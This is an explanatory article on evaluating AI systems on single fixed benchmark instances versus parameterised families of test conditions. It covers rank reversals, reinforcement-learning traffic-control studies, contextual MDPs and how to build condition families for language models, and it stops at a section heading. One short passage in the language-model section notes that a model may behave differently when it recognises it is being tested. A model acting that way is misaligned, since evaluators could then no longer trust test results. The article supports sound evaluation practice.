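# Evaluating models on fixed benchmark instances versus parameterised families of test conditions

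## Fixed test instances, families of test conditions and model rankings

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It consists of tasks, a rule for marking each attempt, and a way of combining the marks into a single number, the benchmark score. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers for a set of mathematics questions, and it may be the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses for a safety test. Researchers rank the systems by score and treat the highest-scoring one as the state of the art.

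An *instance* is a single question, environment or scenario with every detail set. Most benchmarks are *fixed test sets*, meaning that their makers choose a list of instances once and everybody reuses it for every model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional benchmarks this way and explains that the list is reused to keep results comparable. The alternative is to state which features of a test may vary and to test models across the variations. A feature that the evaluator varies is a *parameter*, and all the instances produced by varying one task's parameters form a *family of conditions*. The choice matters because the model that ranks first on one instance may not rank first across the family.

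### From one instance to a family

In traffic signal control, for example, a good controller times the lights at a road junction to keep the average delay per vehicle low. Researchers can compare controllers by simulating one junction and measuring the delay, but the junctions in a city differ in the number of lanes, the permitted turns and the volume of traffic. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ranked control methods on a family of 164 distinct junctions in Salt Lake City, Utah. The ranking differed substantially from the published one.

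Their field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states, the actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. Each simulated junction is one MDP, and Jayawardana and colleagues call a single member of a family a *point MDP*. The task "control the traffic lights" does not specify which junction to simulate, so researchers who publish a result on one junction have chosen it themselves, often without giving a reason. Jayawardana and colleagues found three habits in earlier work. Some researchers pick an instance more or less arbitrarily. Some use a generic instance meant to be typical of the family, such as a standard model of how a cancer progresses. Others simplify, for example by assuming that the instruments in a chemistry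 simulation make no errors.

A school word problem can become a family in the same way. "Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many does she have left?" is one instance, and its answer is 19. Replacing the name and the three numbers with slots gives a *template*. A short program can fill the slots and compute the correct answer each time. With 20 names, 2 to 10 boxes, 5 to 12 pencils in a box and 1 to 10 pencils given away, the template yields 14,400 instances. The evaluator could also vary the wording without changing the correct answer.

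The two examples differ in what the evaluator ranks. Jayawardana and colleagues compared *training methods*, each of which could produce a new controller for every junction. Evaluators of language models (the kind of system behind a chatbot) normally compare *trained models*, and test each one unchanged on every version of the pencil problem.

### Notation

Let c stand for one condition, meaning one setting of all the parameters, and let m stand for a model (or a training method). The score of m under c is s(m,c). Since many systems behave differently on repeated attempts, s(m,c) is the average that would emerge over many attempts. Each condition also has a weight p(c), its share of the final result, and the weights add up to 1. The family score is then

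S(m) = Σ p(c) s(m,c), with the sum running over all conditions c in the family.

Jayawardana and colleagues define overall performance by the same sum and base p(c) on how often each kind of junction occurs in the region. A fixed test set also fits the formula, with all the weight on the listed instances and none on the rest of the family, although few benchmark makers would describe their choice that way.

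### When two models change places

Suppose that two invented models, A and B, take a test under four conditions, with these scores:

| Condition | Model A | Model B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| 2 | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| 4 | 40 | 65 | −25 |
| Equal-weight mean | 60 | 72.5 | −12.5 |

An evaluator whose fixed test happens to be condition 1 will report that A is better by 10 points. Across the family, with equal weights, B is better by 12.5. Both figures are correct. (Unequal weights could put A back in front, but condition 1 would need more than two thirds of the total if the other three shared the remainder equally.)

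A *rank reversal* occurs when two models swap order as the test conditions change. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) defines it formally as a gap between two models' mean scores that is positive under one condition and negative under another. The study tested six large language models (LLMs) as judges of other systems' work, with prompts in eight languages. Of the 15 possible pairs of judges, 7 reversed, and all 7 reversals remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many pairs at once. In the largest reversal, the marks given by OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 35.63 points higher than those given by GPT-5.4 in English and 11.25 points lower in Spanish. A higher average here means more generous marking, so the result does not show that either model is more able.

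Which changes of condition can produce a reversal? Split every score into four parts:

s(m,c) = overall mean + effect of the model + effect of the condition + interaction of model and condition.

Subtracting B's score from A's under the same condition removes the overall mean and the effect of the condition, because both are the same for the two models. The remaining gap is the difference between the two model effects, which is the same under every condition, plus the difference between the two interactions. If the interactions are all zero, the gap is constant, and no choice of conditions or weights can change the ranking. For example, making a test 20 points harder for every model leaves the ranking unchanged. Mahmood and colleagues make the same point about languages. If every judge marked Swahili 5 points too low, the error would cancel in any comparison between judges.

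In the invented example, the overall mean is 66.25. Model A averages 6.25 points below that mean, and scores on condition 1 average 18.75 points above it. Without interaction, A would therefore score 78.75 on condition 1 and B would score 91.25, which matches B's average lead of 12.5 points. The actual scores are 90 for A and 80 for B. The interaction adds 11.25 points to A's score and subtracts 11.25 from B's, which accounts for the whole reversal.

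A reversal in ranking requires an interaction between model and test condition, but not every interaction causes one. If model A led by 10 points under one condition and by 2 under another, there would be an interaction, but A would still rank first under both. Percentage scores often produce interactions like this, because gaps shrink wherever both models get nearly everything right. A reversal happens only when the interaction is large enough to outweigh the average gap between the two models, so nearly equal models change places most easily. The parameters worth varying are therefore those that affect models differently, and identifying them requires scores from more than one model.

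Some interactions are informative rather than errors in the test. Mahmood and colleagues subtract the interaction from judges' scores when the user wants one ranking that holds in all languages, but they warn that this would erase a real difference if some judges are better in some languages. In an early reinforcement learning study, Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) found an informative interaction between learning method and problem. They compared two methods, Sarsa(λ) and CMA-ES, on problems with adjustable parameters and mapped the regions of the problem space that favour each.

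### Measuring agreement between rankings

A *rank correlation* summarises in one number how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that are in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs are in opposite orders. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the models' positions in the two rankings.

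Published values of tau vary widely. *FormInv* (2026) is a protocol for checking whether models still solve mathematics problems after a rewording that keeps the meaning. When the rewording changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o tied for first place with no failures, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet came seventh of nine models, failing on 16.7% of items. When the rewording spelled out a definition, Sonnet came third, failing on 6.0%, and GPT-4o came seventh, failing on 10.0%. Tau between pairs of rewording types ranged from 0.06 to 0.84 in the smaller of two samples and from 0.00 to 0.91 in the larger. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because the most extreme reversals involve groups of 24 and 26 items, where a single item moves a model's score by about four percentage points. The paper therefore treats those reversals as a qualitative signal.

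*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) reports much more stable rankings. It ranked models again using only the benchmark items that show little sign of favouring one line of models over another. Tau between the old and new rankings was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of the comparisons between models from different lines reversed. However, selecting from the same items is a milder change than rewriting the questions, so a ranking that stays stable under it could still change with new wording or new numbers.

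### What fixed test sets do well, and where the concern came from

Fixed sets have several advantages. Anyone can repeat the test exactly, and a model released this year can be tested on the same questions as one from three years ago. Because all models face the same items, none gains from an easier draw. People can check each answer by hand, whereas a mistake in a template spreads to every instance it generates. Fixed sets can also need less computation. Jayawardana and colleagues estimate that a single real-world task can easily contain hundreds or thousands of point MDPs, and their method of comparison may require training a separate controller on each. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) argue for families in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, but they credit shared data sets with letting researchers compare very different methods directly, and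 so with helping machine learning become practical. If the test is itself the problem to be solved, such as a city's one troublesome junction, there is no wider family to consider.

A fixed set of test instances gives no evidence about conditions it does not include. Developers can also tune their models to it. This second worry originated in a dispute about bin packing, the problem of fitting objects into as few containers as possible. Emanuel Falkenauer had published five open benchmark problems. Gent (1997) solved them by hand or with very simple rules and concluded that benchmark problems should be harder. Falkenauer replied in *On method overfitting* (1998) that focusing on a particular set of benchmark problems easily leads to publications of little general use. In *A Response to “On method overfitting”*, Gent (1999) answered that general methods can overfit benchmarks just as special-purpose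 ones can.

Whiteson and colleagues applied the argument to reinforcement learning in their 2009 paper, using an extreme case. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the best strategy is already known. A "learning algorithm" that simply follows this strategy from the start would beat every program that actually learns, but would fail on almost any other task. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), the same group defined *evaluation overfitting* as doing well in the evaluation without doing well across the target distribution, the range of conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. They distinguished this from *fitting*, which is specialising in the target distribution at the expense of everything outside it, and which they consider always desirable. A controller built only for Salt Lake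 City, for example, has not overfitted if that is where it will be used. They also accepted that tests on a single environment can give meaningful results when designers make an honest effort to ignore what they know about it, but even well-meaning designers may use that knowledge without noticing.

Varying only the random starting point does not turn one environment into a family. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) distinguish a program that copes with new runs of the same simulator from one that copes with changes to the simulator's settings.

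### Three claims that a score may support

People who quote a benchmark result may mean that a model is better on these items, that it is better on this family of test conditions, or that it never fails badly on this family. Each claim needs different evidence.

A claim that model A is better than model B on a fixed set of items covers only those items. Once both models have attempted every item, the only statistical uncertainty left is the variation between repeated attempts. A claim that A is better on a family of test conditions means that S(A) is larger than S(B) under stated weights. If the family is too large to test in full, the evaluator has to draw a sample, and the result then depends partly on which instances are drawn. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this distinction in AI 800-3, which is summarised in NIST's *New Report* (2026). *Benchmark accuracy*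 is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the uncertainty intervals were wider for generalized accuracy because they also allow for the selection of the questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wider population is itself an assumption, and treating the benchmark questions as a sample from it does not make them representative.

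The claim that a model "never fails badly on this family" is about the lowest value of s(m,c), so an average cannot establish it. A third invented model with scores of 100, 100, 100 and 0 would have a mean of 75, higher than model B's, despite failing completely under one condition. If 300 instances drawn at random from the 14,400 pencil problems produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but more than 100 instances could still fail. That may be acceptable for arithmetic, but it may not be when a model should never give instructions for making a weapon.

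Readers are most likely to mistake a good average for a guarantee when a benchmark tests safety. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures, and that 170 test only risks their makers had defined in advance, typically with predetermined prompts. They recommend that evaluators call such a proportion an "observed frequency" rather than a probability of unsafe behaviour, because it measures resistance to specific prompts.

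## When a fixed instance gives the wrong ranking: experiments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers can sometimes score methods on every member of a family of test conditions, and then check whether a single member would have given the same ranking. An *agent* is the learning program, and a *policy* is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each state of its environment. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns the policy.

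Besides the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, an MDP has a discount factor γ, which usually makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t. Ault and Sharon, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), describe a road junction as an MDP. The state is the traffic approaching in each lane and the current lights. An action gives a green light to a set of movements that do not cross one another. A traffic simulator supplies the transitions, and the reward may be minus the total waiting time. An extra lane or heavier traffic changes the MDP and may change the best policy.

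### Three ways of choosing one instance

Jayawardana and colleagues began with a small study of three simulated tasks, making five instances of each. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright, and the instances differ in the pendulum's mass and length. In Quad, it steers a two-dimensional quadcopter through an obstacle course, and the lengths of the obstacles vary. In Swimmer, it makes a three-link robot swim forward, and the sizes of the robot's segments vary. The researchers checked that every instance was solvable, then trained three popular algorithms (PPO, TRPO and TD3) from scratch on each one and tested each trained policy on that same instance.

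With five instances, they could imitate the three ways of choosing an instance they had found in earlier work. Any of the five could be the *random* instance, chosen arbitrarily. The *simplified* instance was the one they expected to be easiest, which in Pendulum had a mass of 1 and a length of 1. The *generic* instance used the average parameter values of the other four, which gave a mass of 1.875 and a length of 5.25.

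The simplified instances generally produced better scores than the others, so a researcher who simplifies a task is likely to overstate how well a method performs on it. A method's score on the generic instance, which has the average mass and length, need not equal its average score over the family, because performance can collapse suddenly as a pendulum gets heavier.

The comparison between algorithms also depended on the course. PPO and TRPO performed equally well on the simplified Quad course, but on another course PPO led by about 0.75, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. A researcher who tested only the first course would have called the two algorithms equivalent.

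### Six traffic controllers at 164 junctions

In their main study, Jayawardana and colleagues used six traffic-signal controllers from RESCO, Ault and Sharon's toolkit. Two of them involve no learning. The *fixed-time* controller repeats a timetable of green lights, which the researchers tuned. *Max pressure* gives the green light to the movements with the greatest "pressure", roughly the queue waiting to enter the junction minus the queue on the road beyond it.

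The other four are deep reinforcement learning methods. IDQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action. IPPO uses almost the same neural network but trains it with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. MPLight learns from pressure, and MPLight* is a version with additional sensor data.

The researchers described 345 signalled junctions in Salt Lake City by six features: the number of lanes, their length, the speed limit, the traffic inflow, and the numbers of left-turn and right-turn lanes. They grouped these into 164 distinct junctions, each weighted by how often it occurred. The score was the average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under an untuned fixed-time controller, so a score of 1 matches that controller and lower is better.

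For comparison, the researchers re-ran all six controllers on a single RESCO junction in Ingolstadt, Germany. Jayawardana and colleagues give the two rankings in the slides for their paper:

| Place | Single junction in Ingolstadt | Salt Lake City family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Max pressure | Fixed time (tuned) |
| 2 | IDQN | Max pressure |
| 3 | MPLight | IDQN |
| 4 | IPPO | MPLight |
| 5 | Fixed time (tuned) | MPLight* |
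| 6 | MPLight* | IPPO |

IPPO scored 0.84 on the single junction, which is better than an untuned timetable, but about 1.7 across the family, which is much worse. Both traditional controllers beat all four learned ones across the family.

Of the 15 pairs of controllers, 10 kept their order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33. Four of the five reversals involve the fixed-time controller, and without it tau would be 0.8. The relative order of the learned controllers barely changed. Their ranking against a well-tuned timetable changed more, and that comparison matters more to a city deciding whether to install a learned controller. Max pressure came first even in Ingolstadt, so the result at the single junction showed only that three of the learned controllers beat the timetable, not that learning beats every traditional method.

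The Ingolstadt junction is not a member of the Salt Lake City family, so the comparison changes both the number of junctions and the city. To isolate the effect of the number of junctions, an evaluator would draw the single junction from Salt Lake City too.

### Cartpole, pendulum and half-cheetah

Jayawardana and colleagues also built families from three standard exercises, using the default instance in common benchmark software as the single instance. In cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The researchers combined four pole lengths, four cart masses, four pole masses, three force settings and three strengths of gravity to make 576 instances. The 180 pendulum instances varied in mass, length and gravity. Half-cheetah is a two-dimensional running robot, and its 120 instances varied in gravity, friction and torso mass. All the instances in a family had equal weight.

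On the default cartpole, PPO, TRPO, DQN and ARS all achieved the maximum score of 1.0, so that instance was too easy to tell them apart. Across the family, PPO solved 61% of the instances optimally and TRPO 56%, with DQN third and ARS last. Testing on the family therefore ranked methods that had tied on the default instance, but it did not reverse a ranking. All four methods struggled on nearly 17% of the instances, so those instances did little to separate them.

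In the pendulum task, TRPO was best on the default instance, but another method, SAC, was best across the family. In half-cheetah, SAC and TRPO stayed first and second, while PPO and TD3 swapped third and fourth. Scores varied less between the half-cheetah instances, and the researchers suspect that varying more features would have produced larger differences. A family that varies the wrong parameters, or too few of them, can make a ranking look more stable than it is.

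Researchers who want to show that a method works in general often test it on several tasks, with one instance of each. Jayawardana and colleagues examined whether this practice avoids the problem, using 180 pendulum instances, 120 half-cheetah instances and 120 instances of a version of Mountain Car. They formed every possible set of one instance per task, about 2.6 million sets, and ranked four methods on each:

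| Method | Place on the default instances | Share of sets where it came first | Share of sets where it came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 42.56% | 9.85% |
| TRPO | 2 | 26.23% | 18.33% |
| PPO | 3 | 18.75% | 23.97% |
| TD3 | 4 | 12.46% | 47.85% |

SAC won more often than any other method, so the default instances did identify the most frequent winner. But a different choice of instances would have produced a different winner more than half the time. The 2.6 million sets describe these three families thoroughly, but they are not independent of one another because they reuse the same 420 instances. This experiment also avoids the problem with Ingolstadt, because every instance comes from the family under study.

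Even when methods are scored on a whole family, their ranking can depend on how the family's members are weighted. When Jayawardana and colleagues scored the cartpole methods under five randomly generated sets of weights, PPO was the best method under one set and the worst under another. For example, they say traffic engineers in New York may reasonably weight junctions differently from engineers in Salt Lake City.

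### Why the order changes

Training can fail on some instances and succeed on others. With PPO, the quadcopter learned to reach the goal on three of the five Quad courses. On the other two, it kept crashing into the same obstacle as training went on. One of the five pendulums never swung upright, and one of the five swimmers never reached its goal. When some training runs on an instance succeeded and others failed, the researchers plotted only the successful runs, so their training curves understate how often PPO failed.

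Jayawardana and colleagues hypothesise two causes. The first is that some instances are harder to explore. A quadcopter in a narrow passage has to discover a few precise movements that it would not need in a wide one, and an algorithm that never tries them cannot learn from them. The second is that people design the reward with one instance in mind. The standard pendulum reward encourages the agent to reach the upright position but penalises high torque. A penalty that suits a light pendulum may discourage an agent from ever applying the force that a heavy one needs.

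Neither cause would change a ranking if it affected every method equally. In the traffic study, the scores of the learned controllers varied much more from junction to junction than the scores of the two traditional controllers, so the interaction between method and condition was large.

An invented example shows how occasional failures can mislead an evaluator who tests a single junction. Suppose that lower scores are better, and that a learned controller scores 0.8 at 80% of junctions and 5 at the remaining 20%, where its training fails, while a tuned timetable scores 0.95 everywhere. The learned controller's average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.64, far worse than 0.95. But an evaluator who picks one junction at random has an 80% chance of wrongly ranking the learned controller first. Choosing a typical junction makes this error more likely, because the learned controller wins at typical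 junctions.

A city could install the learned controller where it works and keep the timetable elsewhere. If it knew exactly where training fails, the combined average in this example would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.83, better than either controller alone. The family average is useful for choosing one method to use everywhere, which a city may not need to do.

### Training methods, random seeds and settings

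The researchers trained a new agent on each instance, so a bad score at a junction means that the method failed to train a good controller for it, not that a controller trained at another junction did badly when moved to this one.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an agent to one laboratory rat and a training algorithm to a subspecies of rats. Two agents trained by the same algorithm can perform very differently because they start with different random network weights and then see different data. The random *seed*, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, normally determines these differences. Patterson and colleagues also distinguish an algorithm in general from a *fully specified* one, whose hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the size of each learning step) have definite values.

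Seeds and hyperparameters could each explain part of the rank changes. Jayawardana and colleagues acknowledge that both matter and that both use computing time, but they focus on the variety of instances. When they tested ways to estimate a family score from a sample or from clusters of similar instances, they allowed one training run per instance.

Averaging over the family reduces the noise from running each instance only once. Suppose that changing the seed typically moves the score at one junction by 0.5. If the effects at different junctions are independent and all 164 junctions have equal weight, the average typically moves by only 0.5/√164, or about 0.04. Unequal weights would make this figure somewhat larger. A ranking based on one junction has no such averaging, so it needs repeated runs far more.

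A ranking can change even when the junction stays the same. In the original RESCO results for the single Ingolstadt junction, Ault and Sharon found an average delay of 19.85 seconds for IPPO, 21.48 for IDQN and 28.31 for MPLight*, while ordinary MPLight failed to converge. When Jayawardana and colleagues re-ran the methods there, IDQN and MPLight both finished ahead of IPPO, and MPLight* came last. Three of the six pairs of learned controllers changed order between the two studies, compared with one of the six when Jayawardana and colleagues moved from Ingolstadt to Salt Lake City.

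The scoring method may account for some of IPPO's fall in rank. Ault and Sharon's figures come from the best episode in training, averaged over five seeds, which favours a method that performs well briefly and then deteriorates. They warned that IPPO's results were misleading for this reason. Over the last ten episodes of training, IDQN beat every other learned method on all but one of their six tasks. IPPO therefore loses first place among the learned controllers even on the fixed tasks when scored this way, and the variety of junctions in the family explains only part of its fall.

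Averaging over junctions does not remove the effect of hyperparameters, because a poor setting can hurt a method at every junction. Ault and Sharon used the same hyperparameters for all their tasks, but the fixed-time controller in the Salt Lake City study was tuned. Jayawardana and colleagues defend this as practical, because anyone can tune a timetable on an ordinary computer. The comparison is fair for an engineer who would use each method that way, but it doesn't show how the learned methods would rank if they were tuned as carefully for each junction.

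The number of training runs rises quickly as a study becomes more thorough. In the lecture *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu (2024), who worked on the traffic study, advises at least 10 to 20 training runs for each result. Four learned controllers at 164 junctions need 656 runs with one seed each, and 6,560 with ten, before any tuning.

Jayawardana and colleagues say that their results are not evidence against using deep reinforcement learning for traffic signals. The experiments give good evidence that an evaluator cannot assume a single instance preserves the ranking, but weaker evidence about which controller is best.

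### Families and single junctions in later work

Some of the same researchers later built a much larger family, *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024). It models 16,334 signalled junctions in ten US cities and combines them with different weather, traffic and vehicles to make about a million scenarios. The agent also has a different task, which is to control the speed of some of the vehicles near a junction to reduce the emissions of all the vehicles there. In the main experiments, it controlled a third of the vehicles.

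IntersectionZoo tests whether one trained policy works across many conditions, so it is closer than the earlier study to how evaluators test language models. The researchers trained policies with four popular algorithms and compared them with simulated human driving. They counted a failure when emissions were higher than with human driving or fewer vehicles got through the junction. All four algorithms produced policies with many failures in both Salt Lake City and Atlanta, even when training and testing took place in the same city.

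The researchers then tested the two best algorithms, PPO and DDPG, on combinations of features that had never occurred together in training. Human driving was better in almost all cases. Policies trained in Salt Lake City also performed poorly in Atlanta. These results concern how well policies generalise, so they do not replicate the rank changes of 2022.

Recent studies still test controllers on a single junction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes a learned controller that reduced delays by 11% to 31%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with an optimised vehicle-actuated controller, which responds to passing vehicles. The study used one junction but varied traffic volumes and vehicle routes. A controller trained on one pattern of routes coped with similar patterns but did worse on very different ones. *Reinforcement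 Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that a PPO controller beat both fixed-time and vehicle-actuated control at one junction, including on days with different traffic.

Both studies test a family of traffic conditions at one junction, so neither result contradicts the Salt Lake City ranking. The results support claims about that family, but neither study tested other road layouts.

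### A pilot check before relying on one instance

An evaluator can often tell that one instance is inadequate without scoring a whole family. Training four methods once on each of the 576 cartpole instances takes 2,304 runs. The small study with Pendulum, Quad and Swimmer needed only 15 combinations of algorithm and instance per task to expose conflicting comparisons.

The published RESCO results would also have served as a pilot, because two junctions were enough to show that the ranking of the controllers IPPO and IDQN depended on the junction. On the single Ingolstadt junction, IPPO's delay was 1.63 seconds shorter than IDQN's. On the single Cologne junction, Ault and Sharon measured a delay of 55.07 seconds for IPPO and 26.05 seconds for IDQN.

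To run a pilot, the evaluator tests the systems on the standard instance and perhaps four or five other conditions that are likely to affect them differently. Choosing these conditions at random is less efficient. If the systems' ranking reverses in 20% of a large family, five random conditions will miss every reversal about a third of the time, since 0.8^5 is 0.33. People who know the task can usually choose better. In traffic control, for example, Jayawardana and colleagues name short approach lanes and heavy inflow as likely sources of trouble.

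The pilot should include every serious candidate and at least one simple, well-tuned baseline. In the traffic study, a pilot restricted to learned controllers would have missed the most important change. The evaluator also needs to repeat each test enough times to distinguish a reversal from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating tests on a finished language model takes comparatively little compute, because the model does not need retraining.

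If the order of the systems changes by more than the variation between repeated runs can explain, one fixed instance cannot support a general ranking, and the evaluator has to define a family of test conditions and decide how much weight to give each one. A reversal may not matter if it occurs only under conditions that will never arise in use. If the order holds, the evaluator has some reason to keep the fixed test for ranking these systems, although a new system may fail under conditions where the old ones did not.

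## Defining a family of test conditions for a language model

An evaluator who decides against using a single fixed instance has to specify a set of instances to use instead. Researchers in reinforcement learning do this with a *contextual Markov decision process* (contextual MDP), a set of environments that share a structure and differ in a parameter called the context, such as mass or friction. Much of this approach carries over to language models, but not all of it, because wording behaves differently from physical parameters like these.

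### Contextual MDPs

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) is motivated by websites that choose articles and advertisements for each visitor. The visitor's age, location and device affect how the visit goes but do not change during it. The paper defines a contextual MDP as a set of contexts C, a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function that maps each context c to an ordinary MDP, M(c). All contexts share the same sets of states and actions, but the transition probabilities, rewards and starting state can depend on c.

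Hallak and colleagues chose not to assume how often each context occurs. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a distribution p(c) to the definition. The environment draws a context from p(c) at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task) and keeps it until the episode ends. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward, averaged over the contexts:

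R(π) = Σ p(c) R(π, M(c)).

This is the family score S(m) with a policy in place of the model. Kirk and colleagues exclude a simulator's random noise from the context, just as s(m,c) averages over a model's repeated attempts.

Procgen, a set of video games from OpenAI, is the main example. A program generates each game's levels from seed numbers, so the seed is the context. Researchers train an agent on 200 fixed levels, then score it on the full range. The Distracting Control Suite has contexts that a person can read, such as object colours and camera angle.

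### The same parts in a language-model test

| Contextual MDP | Test of a language model |
|---|---|
| Context c | One setting of the numbers, names, wording, language, tools, scaffold or scenario facts |
| The MDP for context c | One instance |
| Distribution p(c) | The weights of the conditions, or the rule for drawing them |
| Policy | The trained model with its settings |
| Episode | One answer, conversation or attempt at a task |
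| Reward | The mark |

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines answers. A *scenario fact* is something true in the story of the test, such as whether the person asking for access to an account owns it. "Condition" is a clearer word here than "context", because language-model researchers also use "context" for the text that a model reads before it answers.

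Two of the parameters need some care to fit the definition. The model's set of actions must be the same in every context. It stays the same when a tool is removed if the evaluator treats every output as text and lets a call to the missing tool return an error. The context must also stay fixed during a conversation. When a simulated user becomes more insistent, the context is the whole schedule of pressure, which the evaluator sets before the conversation begins.

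As in a contextual MDP, an evaluator of language models can name each parameter, state the distribution, and keep the draw used for development separate from the draw used for testing. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on contextual MDPs, requires the training and evaluation contexts to be disjoint, though their ranges may overlap. For example, an agent trained with masses of 1 and 3 could be tested with a mass of 2. An evaluator of language models can write the prompts and the marking rule using one draw and report scores on another, but rarely controls, or even knows, what the developer trained the model on.

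### Where the comparison breaks down

Jayawardana and colleagues set aside the case of one agent handling the whole family, which is the usual case for language models. They propose two reasons why training succeeds on some instances and fails on others: difficult exploration and rewards designed around one instance. Neither explains why a trained language model answers one version of a question correctly and another wrongly. Kirk and colleagues study a closer parallel, *zero-shot* generalisation, in which an agent trains in some contexts and is then tested in others without further training.

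Because a finished model needs no retraining, an evaluator can afford many more conditions. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested 48 model configurations on a family of 30,000 school mathematics questions. They report 180 GPU-hours of computing, which is less than four per configuration. (These were open models answering short questions. An agent that works on a task for hours costs far more.)

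Physical parameters have a natural scale. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) gives friction, elasticity and mass as typical contexts and assumes that they form a convex set, so any value between two permitted values is also permitted. Phrasings of a request have no such scale, so an evaluator can't test the two ends of a range and hope that the middle behaves similarly. Any list of phrasings is also a sample from a population that nobody has defined.

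Languages can at least be described roughly by measurable features. Enevoldsen and colleagues used features such as the number of web pages written in a language and its grammatical distance from English. These explained 92% of the variation in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the interaction between model and language. Models can change rank from one language to another only if there is such an interaction, so the features predict which languages are hard much better than they predict which model will do unusually badly in one of them. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where its size and the features of English implied 75%.

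Making a pendulum heavier doesn't change the goal of getting it upright, but a small change to the wording of a question can change the right answer. If "Maya buys 7 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5 pencils", she has 37 pencils left. If the second part is reworded to "gives 5 of them away", a reader may take "them" to mean the boxes, which leaves her with 12 pencils.

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is taking a test. An invented company with an implausible name or a suspiciously convenient set of files could reveal that the scenario is a test. Averaging over a family does not remove this problem if every instance comes from the same template and contains the same clue. The evaluator can treat the suspicious details as a separate parameter and vary them, but can't be sure of having found them all.

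### Stating the construct and sorting the parameters

The evaluator first chooses the *construct*, the property that the test is meant to measure. Two evaluators can use the same questions to measure different constructs. Enevoldsen and colleagues told each model to put its final number in a box, using a standard typesetting command, and marked an answer wrong if their software could not find the number. Compliance with this instruction ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi. They treat following the instruction as part of the task, which is reasonable if a user's software has to read the answer. But an evaluator who wants to measure only mathematical ability would need a more forgiving marking rule, because otherwise the Marathi scores would partly reflect formatting.

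The evaluator then lists the features of the test that could vary and decides whether changing each one should change the correct behaviour. The table below shows these choices for the pencil problem, which starts with 4 boxes of 6 pencils and an answer of 19, and for an invented safety test in which a user asks for help getting into a locked account.

| Parameter | Example of a change | Correct behaviour |
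|---|---|---|
| Name | Maya becomes Omar | Same: 19 |
| Language | English becomes Danish | Same: 19 |
| Irrelevant detail | "Two of the boxes are blue" | Same: 19 |
| Number of boxes | 4 becomes 7 | Changes to 37 |
| Tone of the request | Polite becomes impatient | Same: help |
| Owner of the account | The user becomes the user's former partner | Changes to refusal |

A family needs some parameters that should change the model's response and some that should not. If the safety test varied only the tone of the request, a model that refused every request would be perfectly consistent, and so would a model that helped everyone. Also varying who owns the account would expose both models, because the correct response depends on the owner.

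It can be hard to tell whether changing a parameter should change the correct answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave models mathematics questions with added clauses that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. That result depends on the clauses really being irrelevant. Suppose a question asks how many pencils Maya has, and the answer is 19. Adding "Two of the pencils are broken" leaves the answer at 19 for a reader who counts broken pencils, but perhaps not for one who assumes that Maya throws them out. When competent people disagree about whether a change affects the answer, the evaluator should rewrite the instance or drop it.

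### Ranges and constraints

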